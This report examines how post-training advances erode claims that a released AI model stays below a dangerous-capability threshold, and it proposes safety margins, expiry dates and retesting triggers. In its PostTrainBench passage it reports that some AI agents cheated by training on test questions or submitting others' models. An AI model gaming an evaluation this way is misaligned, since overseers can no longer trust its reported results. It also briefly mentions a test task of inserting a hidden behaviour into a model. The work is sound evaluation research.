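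The main measure was coverage error, which is the percentage of new models at or below the old boundary minus the intended 98%. If 200 new models appear and the boundary still holds, about 4 should score above it. If 10 do, coverage is 95% and the coverage error is −3 points, which suggests that the boundary has moved up. If none do, coverage is 100% and the error is +2 points, the highest possible value.

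The coverage error stayed within 2 points on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR. On MATH Lvl 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more new models than expected scored above the old boundary, most clearly in the earliest comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary in mathematics as consistently advancing. But when they plotted scores against model size instead of compute, the curves for MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval rose at first and then tended to level off.

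A coverage error within 2 points is a loose standard. In the example above, it allows up to 8 models above the boundary, twice the intended number. Coverage error also ignores distance, so a model that beats the boundary by 40 points counts the same as one that beats it by half a point. Averaged over all tests and periods, the fitted curves missed the intended coverage by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored training compute missed it by 3.6. Since leaving out the most important variable adds only 1.4 points of error, a small coverage error is weak evidence that the best attainable score has not changed.

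### New fine-tuning on old base models

These comparisons also mix improvements in fine-tuning with improvements in base models. A boundary groups models by the compute used in their initial training, and models with the same compute can have completely different weights. The leaderboard had fewer than ten models built on Qwen2.5-14B in each period before October 2024, but 185 in the first quarter of 2025. If the initial training of newer base models included more mathematics, the boundary would rise even if fine-tuning did not improve.

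New base models could have a large effect. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of their data. Developers trained newer models of this size on more and better data, so these figures don't show how much of the rise came from fine-tuning methods. An evaluator who treated the whole rise as drift on unchanged weights would probably overestimate that drift greatly.

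Zhang and colleagues also took models released after the leaderboard closed, up to March 2026, and separated those built on base families already on the leaderboard from those built on new ones. They compared each group with the boundary for January to March 2025. The first group comes closer to measuring drift, because its base models were already available when the boundary was fitted and only the fine-tuning was new.

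The paper reports the outcome in plots and words, without numbers. The old boundary still lay above the best later scores on every test except MATH Lvl 5, where several notable outliers exceeded it. The arrangement of the plots suggests that these outliers came from the new base families. The boundary in mathematics rose mainly among models with the most training compute, with little sign of a general improvement among the rest.

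If the outliers all belong to new families, up to a year of newer fine-tuning did not visibly raise the top scores from old base families, even in mathematics. This is the best aggregate evidence that drift can be slow. But the newly evaluated models were mostly popular downloads and some recent releases from well-known laboratories. Teams with the best methods usually apply them to the newest base models, so perhaps few people tried those methods on the old weights. The published breakdown by base family doesn't separate models released before and after the leaderboard closed, so it's hard to judge how thorough the test was.

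### Why some boundaries moved and others did not

Zhang and colleagues interpret their results to mean that fine-tuning adds little to a model's factual knowledge but can greatly improve its reasoning. Consistent with this, untuned base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval.

However, this account doesn't fit every test, because BBH and MUSR mainly test reasoning and their boundaries were stable. How much fine-tuning helps on a test may better predict whether its boundary will move. Fine-tuning helped most on IFEval and MATH Lvl 5, the two tests with moving boundaries, and much less on the other four. As an early warning, a developer could compare the base model's score with that of its best fine-tuned version. If the difference is large, newer methods probably have more room to raise the score.

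By analogy, scores on a test of facts about pathogens should be fairly stable, while scores on hacking and debugging laboratory protocols should change faster. The analogy is weak because the people who tuned the leaderboard's models were not trying to improve them at hacking or debugging protocols. Each forecast also looked only one period ahead, and a shift too small to notice in three months could matter after two years. All the models were tested with the same procedure, so gains from tools or better scaffolding would not appear.

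Zhang and colleagues point out that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute. In their method, this would show up as negative coverage error in the following period, which is useful for updating a forecast but too late for someone who has already published weights. An older version of the leaderboard is another reason for caution. Scores on several of its tests, including GSM8K's school word problems, rose sharply between the first two periods. The researchers suspect that these tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

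Many of the large gains from retraining GLM-4.5-Air came on long tasks with tools, which the leaderboard did not test, so they don't necessarily conflict with the slow drift on old base families.

### The best of many fine-tuned versions

Another way to keep the base weights constant is to compare many fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested over 2,000 models descended from four sets of base weights, looking for rarely downloaded versions that outperformed every popular one.

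| Base weights | MMLU (knowledge), popular version | MMLU, best found | GSM8K (word problems), popular version | GSM8K, best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 73.9 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 67.8 | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 | 71.6 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.6 | 66.2 | 40.6 | 80.7 |

Mathematics scores again rose more than knowledge scores in most cases, but Mistral-7B still gained 9.6 points on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, more than the 9-point margin in the earlier worked example. It is the oldest of the four models, from 2023, and started with the lowest scores. The two Qwen models had less room to improve. An average across models would hide these differences, and a rate of drift measured on one model is a poor guide to another.

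The results are undated, so they show the size of the improvement but not its speed. They may also be somewhat too high, because choosing the best of several hundred models on one sample of questions favours models that scored well by luck, and some may have been trained on similar questions. But nobody had organised these fine-tuners to get the most from any particular weights, and a determined group might do better.

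Kahana and colleagues also found that over 90% of the best versions had no documentation of the skill they were best at. A developer who follows announcements and popular downloads could therefore miss the model that disproves its claim. Testing every model would take a lot of computation, but their search method usually found one of the three best with an average of 50 questions per candidate.

### Fixed base models and a fixed budget

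The closest thing to a dated series is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which uses AI agents as the trainers. It gave agents four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each, and seven tests. For each pairing of model and test, an agent had ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to raise the score as far as it could. It could search the web, gather data and choose any method, but it got no starter code and could not train on the test questions. Renting the chip would cost up to about $30 per pairing.

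Scores rose as the agents improved, although the base weights and computing time stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reached a weighted average of 9.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reached 17.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2% when the researchers published their results in March 2026. The *PostTrainBench* summary for the machine-learning conference ICML puts the best agent at about 28%. *TrainExplorer* later reported 36.2% for OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which chooses from a library of published training methods and changes one part of the training at a time. Versions fine-tuned by the base models' own developers average 51.1%.

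The increase from 9.9% to 39.0% overstates how much more capability the agents brought out. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, largely because they often failed to answer in the required format. When Rank and colleagues included a few solved examples in the prompt, the same models averaged 18.1% without any training, more than either of the first two agents achieved. The 18.1% average is therefore a fairer starting point than 7.5%.

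| Test | Base models, examples in prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | *TrainExplorer* | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
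| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |

Opus 4.6 clearly beat the prompted base models only at function calling, while the later system beat them on all seven tests. The later system improved least on competition mathematics and science questions, so mathematics scores do not always rise quickly when the budget is small. Function calling improved most, probably because a short training run can teach a model the exact format of a call.

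Except in function calling, this series does not show $S(t)$ rising for a well-funded adversary, because the developers had already obtained higher scores from the same weights. It shows how much more someone with little money and no training expertise can get by handing the work to an agent. An upper-bound claim about such a person would have become outdated within months, even though neither the weights nor the computing budget changed. (The fee for using the agent comes on top, and it varies widely. Running Opus 4.6 on all 28 combinations cost $600 to $750.)

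The scores are also noisy. Across three runs, the function-calling average for Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of almost 18 points. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had fine-tuned. When an AI judge caught the cheating, Rank and colleagues gave the run the untrained model's score, but any cheating the judge missed would inflate the averages. The study did not cover much larger models or training for a dangerous skill.

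### Hacking, agent tasks and biology

Researchers have measured how hacking results change with the attacker's computing budget more carefully than how they change over time. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) assumes an attacker who can divide limited computing between improving an agent beforehand and running it. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, small budgets brought substantial gains, especially when the attacker could start afresh after a failed attempt. Refining the prompt over several rounds could work better than trying again. An estimate based on repeated attempts, such as the 367 attempts OpenAI calculated for gpt-oss, may therefore overstate how much effort an attacker needs.

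*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents' success on hacking challenges rises steadily with the money spent on each one. A developer with such a budget curve for its own model can estimate the part of drift that comes from falling prices by reading off how many points a given fall in price would add. It does not capture the effect of new methods, which would raise the whole curve.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) studied agents that play games, receive feedback and revise the material they save for later games. In a difficult version of chess, Claude Fable 5 improved from 37.5% to 73.3% on held-out games, and Claude Opus 5 from 25.0% to 66.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. Several other models barely changed, and a few got worse. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. These improvements come from practice within one experiment, so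 they are not a yearly rate of drift. But models responded very differently to the same chance to practice, which is another reason not to apply an average rate to a particular model.

No published series appears to track the best attainable biology score on one set of weights over time. The nearest substitutes are general tests of scientific knowledge such as GPQA, where scores on old weights have mostly risen slowly. These tests don't cover the practical skill of finding mistakes in a laboratory protocol, on which OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss largely depended. A developer who assumes a rate of drift for that skill is relying on judgement rather than direct measurements.

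## Setting a safety margin and an expiry date

Rearranging the inequality $M + E + D(t) < T$ shows how much drift, $D(t)$, a claim can absorb:

$$D(t) < T - M - E.$$

The safety margin is the distance from the measured score $M$ to the threshold $T$. The error $E$ uses up part of it, and the rest is room for drift. A developer can estimate when that room will run out in five steps:

1. Choose the threshold before the test, as a score on that test.
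2. State the error, using the largest shortfall the evaluators find plausible.
3. Estimate a range for monthly drift on this kind of task.
4. Divide the room by the monthly drift, and count that many months from the day of the test.
5. Bring the date forward to allow for sudden advances.

Many developers would struggle with the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve developers and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often rest on words such as "severe", which provide no number to subtract a test score from. A developer without a better number can use a cautious stand-in, such as the score of human experts, provided it chooses the number before seeing the results.

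Evaluators can repeat a test to find out how much of the error is noise, but they have to estimate by judgment how much capability they failed to bring out. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models requires developers to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps or limitations in their evaluations.

Later results on similar weights and tasks are a better guide to the drift than an average across models, but even they give only a range.

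### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes a model for hacking, and it scores 48 on a test with a threshold of 60. The evaluators think the score may be up to 4 points too low, which leaves $60 - 48 - 4 = 8$ points for gains from later fine-tuning techniques. If those techniques add 1 point a month, the claim that the model is below the threshold stays valid for eight months, but if they add 3 points a month, it stays valid for less than three.

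| Allowance for error | Room for drift | Months at 1 point a month | Months at 3 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |

Every point of error that better testing can rule out keeps the claim valid for another month at the slower rate, but only about ten more days at the faster rate.

If the test took place on 1 March, the claim expires on 1 November at the slower rate and around 21 May at the faster one. Training methods keep improving while the developer prepares the release, so if the model comes out on 1 May, the claim has only six months left at the slower rate and about three weeks at the faster one.

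The developer should plan on the faster rate unless there is good evidence for the slower one. If the expiry date is too early, the developer has to run an extra evaluation, but if it is too late, people keep relying on a claim that is no longer true.

### The same calculation in compute

A developer can also express the margin in training compute. Suppose that, after an allowance for error, a model would need four times as much training compute to reach the threshold. If post-training enhancements bring a compute-equivalent gain of $g$ each year, a margin of $m$ lasts

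$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

The formula uses logarithms because gains multiply, so two successive twofold gains use up a fourfold margin. If enhancements produce a threefold gain each year, the fourfold margin lasts $\ln 4 / \ln 3 \approx 1.26$ years, or about 15 months. If they produce a tenfold gain each year, it lasts about 7 months. Both rates are assumptions. Doubling the margin to eightfold would add about eight months at the slower rate and less than four at the faster one.

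This calculation assumes steady progress, but a single fivefold advance would exceed a fourfold margin at once. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5. A new method may add less on top of the enhancements a careful evaluator has already applied, so not every new method would exceed such a margin. But a margin smaller than the effect of a typical past enhancement offers little protection against the next one.

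### Why sudden advances need a different calculation

Averaging sudden advances into a monthly rate makes a claim look safer than it is. Suppose researchers find a ten-point improvement once every two years on average. That is about 0.42 points a month, so an 8-point margin would seem to last 19 months. But the first such improvement would exceed the margin and invalidate the claim, and it could come next week.

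If these advances arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every 24 months, the probability that none has arrived after $t$ months is

$$P(t) = e^{-t/24}.$$

The probability that the claim still holds is $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$ after six months and about 0.45 after 19 months, so the claim has probably already failed by the date that the monthly average suggests.

To set an expiry date, the developer has to decide how much risk of failure it can accept before the next test. If the limit is 10%, then

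$$t = -24 \ln 0.9 \approx 2.5 \text{ months}.$$

A limit of 5% allows only about five weeks.

A wider margin helps because fewer advances are large enough to cross it. Suppose advances of more than 8 points come once every two years, but advances of more than 20 points come only once every ten. Widening the margin from 8 points to 20 then moves the 10% date from two and a half months away to more than a year away.

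The effects of gradual drift and sudden advances also add up. In the invented example, drift of 3 points a month would use up 7.5 of the 8 points in two and a half months. By then, even a very small advance would invalidate the claim. The expiry date should therefore be earlier than either calculation gives on its own.

Advances may also come in clusters. For example, when a company releases a strong new model, many teams can use it as a teacher at about the same time. Assuming a constant rate would then understate the danger just after such a release and overstate it in quiet periods.

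### Anthropic's 2023 rule

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set numerical margins in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). One test covered a model's ability to act on its own and spread copies of itself. It used tasks that would take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as fine-tuning another model to insert a hidden behaviour. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

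Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, because it expected that such a model could easily be improved to succeed much more often. This fits later evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. As a separate precaution, Anthropic set the threshold at only half of the tasks, so that a model would reach it before becoming as capable as Anthropic feared.

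Even so, ten tries are not many. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of them has a $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ chance of passing a task. The policy listed five tasks as placeholders. A model with that success rate on all five would pass at least three about 77% of the time, so the test would miss it in nearly a quarter of cases.

The policy also allowed for what an attacker might spend. It treated a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost could make it so. Most of the enhancements in the survey by Davidson and colleagues fell below that limit, but a few forms of fine-tuning cost more. Evaluators could spend roughly $1,000 on running the model for each attempt at a task, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. They were to raise this budget to account for known efficiency improvements they had not yet implemented.

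Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute during training. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase, so a model that grew by the full fourfold between tests would have a factor of $6/4 = 1.5$ left. If enhancements multiplied effective compute by 3 each year, they would use up this remainder in a little over four months. If they multiplied it by 10, they would do so in about two. Anthropic's separate check for better fine-tuning, made every three months, would have come before the remainder ran out at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

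### From numbers to arguments

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and the science of evaluations is not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer a model needs.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), evaluators had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A technique counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic included a safety margin in case someone fine-tuned the model through its service, or stole it, in the months after the test. It acknowledged that these future effects were very difficult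 to estimate.

This standard depends heavily on what counts as "surprising". If a large advance comes once every two years on average, the chance of at least one within six months is 22%. An evaluator who set all such advances aside as surprising would ignore that risk.

The version that took effect in July 2026 contains no numerical buffer. Anthropic now describes its thresholds in words. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it sets out the evidence and argues how much risk remains. This lets it consider evidence that a fixed rule would leave out, but outsiders cannot work out how long a report's conclusion should stay valid unless the report gives the measured score, the error and the assumed drift.

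Other developers have also been vague about the size of their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one policy that lets the developer test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. The policy doesn't explain how the developer sets that buffer.

### Lower thresholds for open weights

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Their main reasons are that developers lose control of an open-weight model after release and that a skilled team may remove its safeguards and share the result with less skilled users. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-4.5-Air.

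Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold $T$ should be. They also want evaluators to measure what a well-resourced actor could get from the weights through fine-tuning. If the score $M$ comes from a model whose refusals have been trained away, it already reflects the loss of those safeguards, so lowering $T$ for the same reason would count that loss twice.

The length of time the claim has to cover is a better reason for a lower limit. In the invented example, the error is 4 points and the drift is 1 point a month. If the developer hosts the model and retests it after six months, the developer needs 6 points of room for drift and can accept a measured score of up to 50. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for three years, it needs 36 points and can accept a score of no more than 20.

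Sudden advances make the difference larger. If large advances happen once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in three years is 78%. To keep the chance of an advance exceeding the margin in that time below 10%, the margin would have to be wide enough that only advances seen about once in 28 years could exceed it.

Three years is also an assumption, and attackers may lose interest in an old model sooner if better ones become available. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model's classification to fall if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. It did not allow the classification to fall simply because other companies' language models were just as dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". Tse and colleagues give more weight to such comparisons and ask for only light measures when a release is well below the frontier.

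They also make the threshold depend on how well a society can protect itself. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon. Better defences can therefore raise $T$ and keep a claim valid for longer, but a developer should not count on defences that don't yet exist.

### Whether anyone can forecast drift

These calculations require a rate of drift that developers often don't know, especially in biology. Even a few years without a sudden large advance may be weak evidence that such advances are rare. If they came once a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Three years without one are therefore barely enough to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and at that rate a claim with a 10% risk limit would expire in less than six weeks.

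However, a developer that leaves no room for drift is also making a forecast, because it assumes there will be none. Stating a range at least shows others what the developer is assuming. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code, requires developers to make a related forecast of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give time ranges or probability distributions and draw on surveys or joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates concern new models, but a developer could present its forecast of drift on old weights in the same way.

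In its 2025 policy, Anthropic called for informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would do on the same tasks in the next round of testing. A developer that records such forecasts and later repeats the test can see how wrong they were and adjust the next expiry date.

For a model far below the threshold, a rough forecast may be enough. The model in the first section with 39 points of room would still take 13 months to reach the threshold at 3 points a month, twice the rate assumed there. Close to the threshold, whether the model is acceptable depends on the forecast, and present evidence is too weak to settle the question. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a sensible default for such cases, which was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it was far enough below.

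### Harmless releases that a wide margin would block

That default also restricts some harmless models. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. A developer can respond by strengthening the safeguards on a hosted model, but it may have to withhold the weights of an open-weight model. In the three-year example, a developer could not publish any model that scored above 20, although the threshold is 60. Tse and colleagues write that users would lose benefits such as independent safety research, the ability to process sensitive data locally, and models that defenders can adapt and run on their own systems.

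This is a good reason to avoid margins that are wider than the evidence requires. According to Anthropic's change log, predefined tests can be overly conservative compared with the real threshold of concern. Under the 2023 policy, if a model triggered a test but further analysis showed that it was not close to being dangerous, Anthropic could design new evaluations before continuing its training. A developer can also reduce the error by testing more thoroughly, which leaves more room for drift without raising the threshold.

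Developers can still offer limited access to a model that fails to meet the margin for open release. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted access for models whose risks are tolerable only with safeguards. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.ai offered wider access, and Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

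While a developer still controls the weights, it can try each new training method on them and replace part of its forecast with measurements. Six months of testing might show that scores are rising by 3 points a month instead of the 1 the developer had assumed, while there is still time to keep the weights private. It will not show what people will be able to do with the model in three years.

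## How often frameworks and laws require a new assessment

Giving an upper-bound claim an expiry date has little effect unless someone has to retest the model when the claim expires. Many existing retesting requirements come from developers' own safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks. For an upper-bound claim, what matters most is whether a framework covers models already released and whether it treats better fine-tuning methods as a reason to retest them.

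The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of leading AI developers, lists two good practices: leaving room for better techniques and treating results as having a "limited validity time frame". But the report doesn't suggest a particular interval or require developers to name a date.

### Anthropic's move from three months to six

Under the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to check every three months whether better fine-tuning had made its models more dangerous. A year later, Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and the teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months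 because, according to its change log, the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

Testing less often but more carefully is reasonable only if drift is slow. A longer interval lets more drift build up between tests, but a less hurried test may have a smaller error. Suppose a hurried test can underestimate the best score by up to 7 points and a careful one by up to 3. The table shows how far the true best score could be above the measured one just before the next test.

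| Drift | Hurried test every 3 months | Careful test every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | 7 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 3 points a month | 7 + 9 = 16 | 3 + 18 = 21 |

Lengthening the interval between assessments from three months to six helps only if it reduces the error in each assessment by more than the error that builds up over the extra three months. Anthropic estimated neither amount, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made its claims more or less reliable.

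The policy that took effect in May 2025 applied the six-month rule to "both new and existing models". Anthropic would run a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A model counted as notably more capable if its results on automated tests corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated.

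This wording fits an upper-bound claim well because it covers models whose weights have not changed and names progress in fine-tuning as a reason to reassess them. In practice, though, it worked as a fixed interval. Anthropic had no measure of how much the new methods added, so it counted six calendar months regardless of how much fine-tuning had improved. For sudden advances, the policy relied on the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who could order a full assessment at any time.

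### Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, Anthropic no longer counts accumulated fine-tuning methods and instead commits to publishing a Risk Report "every 3-6 months". Each report covers every model publicly deployed on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication, including older models still in service.

For each of these models, Anthropic presents capability evaluations and any other evidence it considered, though it may analyse similar models together. It does not commit to fine-tuning every model again for each report, so a new report could rely on an old test.

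Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis in two situations. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of automating research or of high-stakes misalignment (serious harm from a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend), and it then has 30 days to publish. Neither rule requires a new analysis before the next regular report if someone outside the company invents a fine-tuning method that makes an existing model more dangerous.

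A reader may therefore be relying on evidence about seven months old, since the evidence can be 30 days old at publication and the next report can come six months later. Anthropic says it wants each report to stay applicable for several months. At 1 point of drift a month, the claim in the previous section's invented example would barely last the seven months. At 3 points a month, people could keep relying on it for about four months after it had failed.

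The scope also leaves out models that Anthropic has withdrawn, although Anthropic may choose to include them. If someone stole a model's weights before it was withdrawn, later reports don't have to cover what the thief could do with newer methods.

For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that even stolen or modified weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. That argument has to hold against later fine-tuning. Without a rule for reopening it when methods improve, reassessment depends on someone at the company noticing that the argument may no longer hold.

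About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review should catch a missing or late Risk Report, but it doesn't cover whether the report's conclusions were right.

### Other developers' commitments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for capabilities that could cause severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

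OpenAI reused its August 2025 tests for the gpt-oss-safeguard models, and in explaining why, it discussed only its own changes. This shows how easily a developer can overlook outsiders' work when reassessing a model.

The most detailed comparison of such policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025. It scores the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework.

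Scores for analysing and evaluating risk were especially low, with a median of 17%. A developer that copied the best commitment made by any of the twelve companies on each criterion in this group would score only 39%. It would score 75% if it did the same for governance, where companies can adopt practices from older industries. The reviewers suggest that some of the practices needed to analyse AI risks may not exist yet.

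These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a developer may test more or less often than its framework requires. But outsiders judging an upper-bound claim usually have only the written commitments, and phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell when a new test is due. The reviewers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic's change log at least shows that the interval doubled and gives the company's reason.

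### What the laws add

By the end of 2025, the European Union and California had both written safety frameworks into regulation. The EU's AI Act imposes legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show compliance by signing the code of practice. Signatories must supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers of leading models to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though the reviewers say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

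Such a fine makes a framework's exact wording important. If a developer promises a new assessment every six months and takes seven, a regulator can easily show that it broke the promise. If it promises only to reassess "as appropriate", the regulator would have to argue about what was appropriate. A penalty for breaking voluntary promises may therefore encourage developers to make vague ones, unless the law also sets a minimum.

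The framework that a regulator enforces may also differ from the developer's best-known one. Anthropic has separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including those of SB 53, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. A developer covered by either law should check the current legal text for deadlines that apply regardless of the commitments in its framework.

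Outsiders who improve a model can take on duties of their own. Tse and colleagues note that under the EU code, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A start-up that greatly improves an open-weight model might have to assess the new version itself. If it published the assessment, the original developer would learn that its upper bound was out of date. The developer would not learn this from a criminal group that improved the model, because the group would not publish its results.

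### Triggers for a new test

Tse and colleagues propose that events, instead of dates, trigger new assessments. They want developers to "re-test the affected components whenever a material change occurs" in any of five areas: training data, post-training methods, model architecture, the model's ability to use tools and act as an agent, or how the developer releases it. They say developers should not just rely on earlier safety assessments after such a change.

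Two of these triggers directly affect claims about fine-tuning. A change in post-training methods can make an old score too low, and a change in how the model is released can make the score irrelevant. For example, a developer might have tested a hosted model assuming that customers could fine-tune it only through a supervised service. If the developer later publishes the weights, people can use any fine-tuning method they like, so the model needs a new test even though it hasn't changed.

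The triggers appear in the framework's section on analysis before deployment and are most naturally read as covering changes that the developer itself makes. The framework doesn't make it a trigger when a university laboratory or another company finds a better training method, and the developer may not know that this has happened.

Other parts of the framework suggest that the trigger should apply to any material change in the post-training methods available to outsiders. Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring modified versions that people publish, and they allow that a model could move into the most dangerous category after release. Both points assume that outsiders can make a released model more dangerous.

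A developer would then have to define "material", and the definition should depend on how much room the model has left. If the developer retested whenever a new method raised a similar model's score by more than a quarter of that room, the limit would be 2 points for a model with 8 points of room and almost 10 for one with 39.

### Intervals and triggers compared

Fixed intervals and triggers fail in different ways, as the following table shows.

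| | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost | Who must follow new research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Gradual drift, including gains that nobody announces, if the test uses current methods | A sudden advance, until the next test | Tests in quiet periods, and pressure to hurry | The evaluators, before each test |
| Trigger | A published advance, soon after it appears | Secret methods, and many small gains that each fall below the limit | Constant monitoring, false alarms and unplanned tests | Someone, all the time |
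| Both | Most published advances early, and slow gains at the next scheduled test | Secret methods that the evaluators cannot reproduce | The scheduled tests plus a few more | A permanent monitor and the evaluators |

The main weakness of triggers is that they can miss small gains that add up. Suppose a developer has a margin of 8 points and retests only when a method adds more than 2 points. Eight methods that add 1 point each could use up the margin without triggering a test.

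Fixed intervals work poorly when advances are sudden. Suppose again that a large advance arrives once every two years on average and always invalidates the claim, and that the developer corrects the claim at the next test. If tests are six months apart, the correction comes an average of three months after the advance, so the claim is wrong for about 3 months in every 24, or 12.5% of the time. Testing every three months halves this to about 6% but requires eight tests in two years instead of four.

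A trigger can achieve much of the same improvement with fewer tests. Suppose the developer keeps the six-month interval but also notices half of the large advances and finishes a new test within a month of each. The other half go untested for an average of three months, until the next scheduled test. The average delay falls to two months, and the claim is wrong about 8% of the time. Over two years, this takes four scheduled tests and an average of half an extra test, plus any caused by false alarms. With the trigger alone, the developer would miss the other half of the advances.

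A month is a plausible time for an extra test, but it leaves little time to spare. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparisons based mostly on automated benchmarks take days. For a model close to a threshold, tests of the specific skills that are bottlenecks to a serious attack take from a few days to a couple of weeks. These times start when the evaluators receive the model, so any new fine-tuning would take additional time. Realistic simulations of an attack with human participants take far more resources, and the Forum doubts that developers can run them for every model.

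Someone also has to watch for new methods. The developer knows its model best and has the money to test it, but it has a commercial reason not to find a problem. Independent researchers don't have that conflict, and they can test an open-weight model as soon as a new method appears, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a hosted one. Announcements won't reveal everything, since the best fine-tuned versions are often undocumented.

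The same method can affect many models, so it would be wasteful for every developer to follow the literature separately. One organisation could monitor new methods, test the promising ones on a few open models and tell all developers how many points each one added to the models' scores. Tse and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for misuse, with shared early warnings and a common response to incidents. Each developer could then compare the reported gain with the gap between its own model's score and the threshold.

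### Whether newer models make retesting pointless

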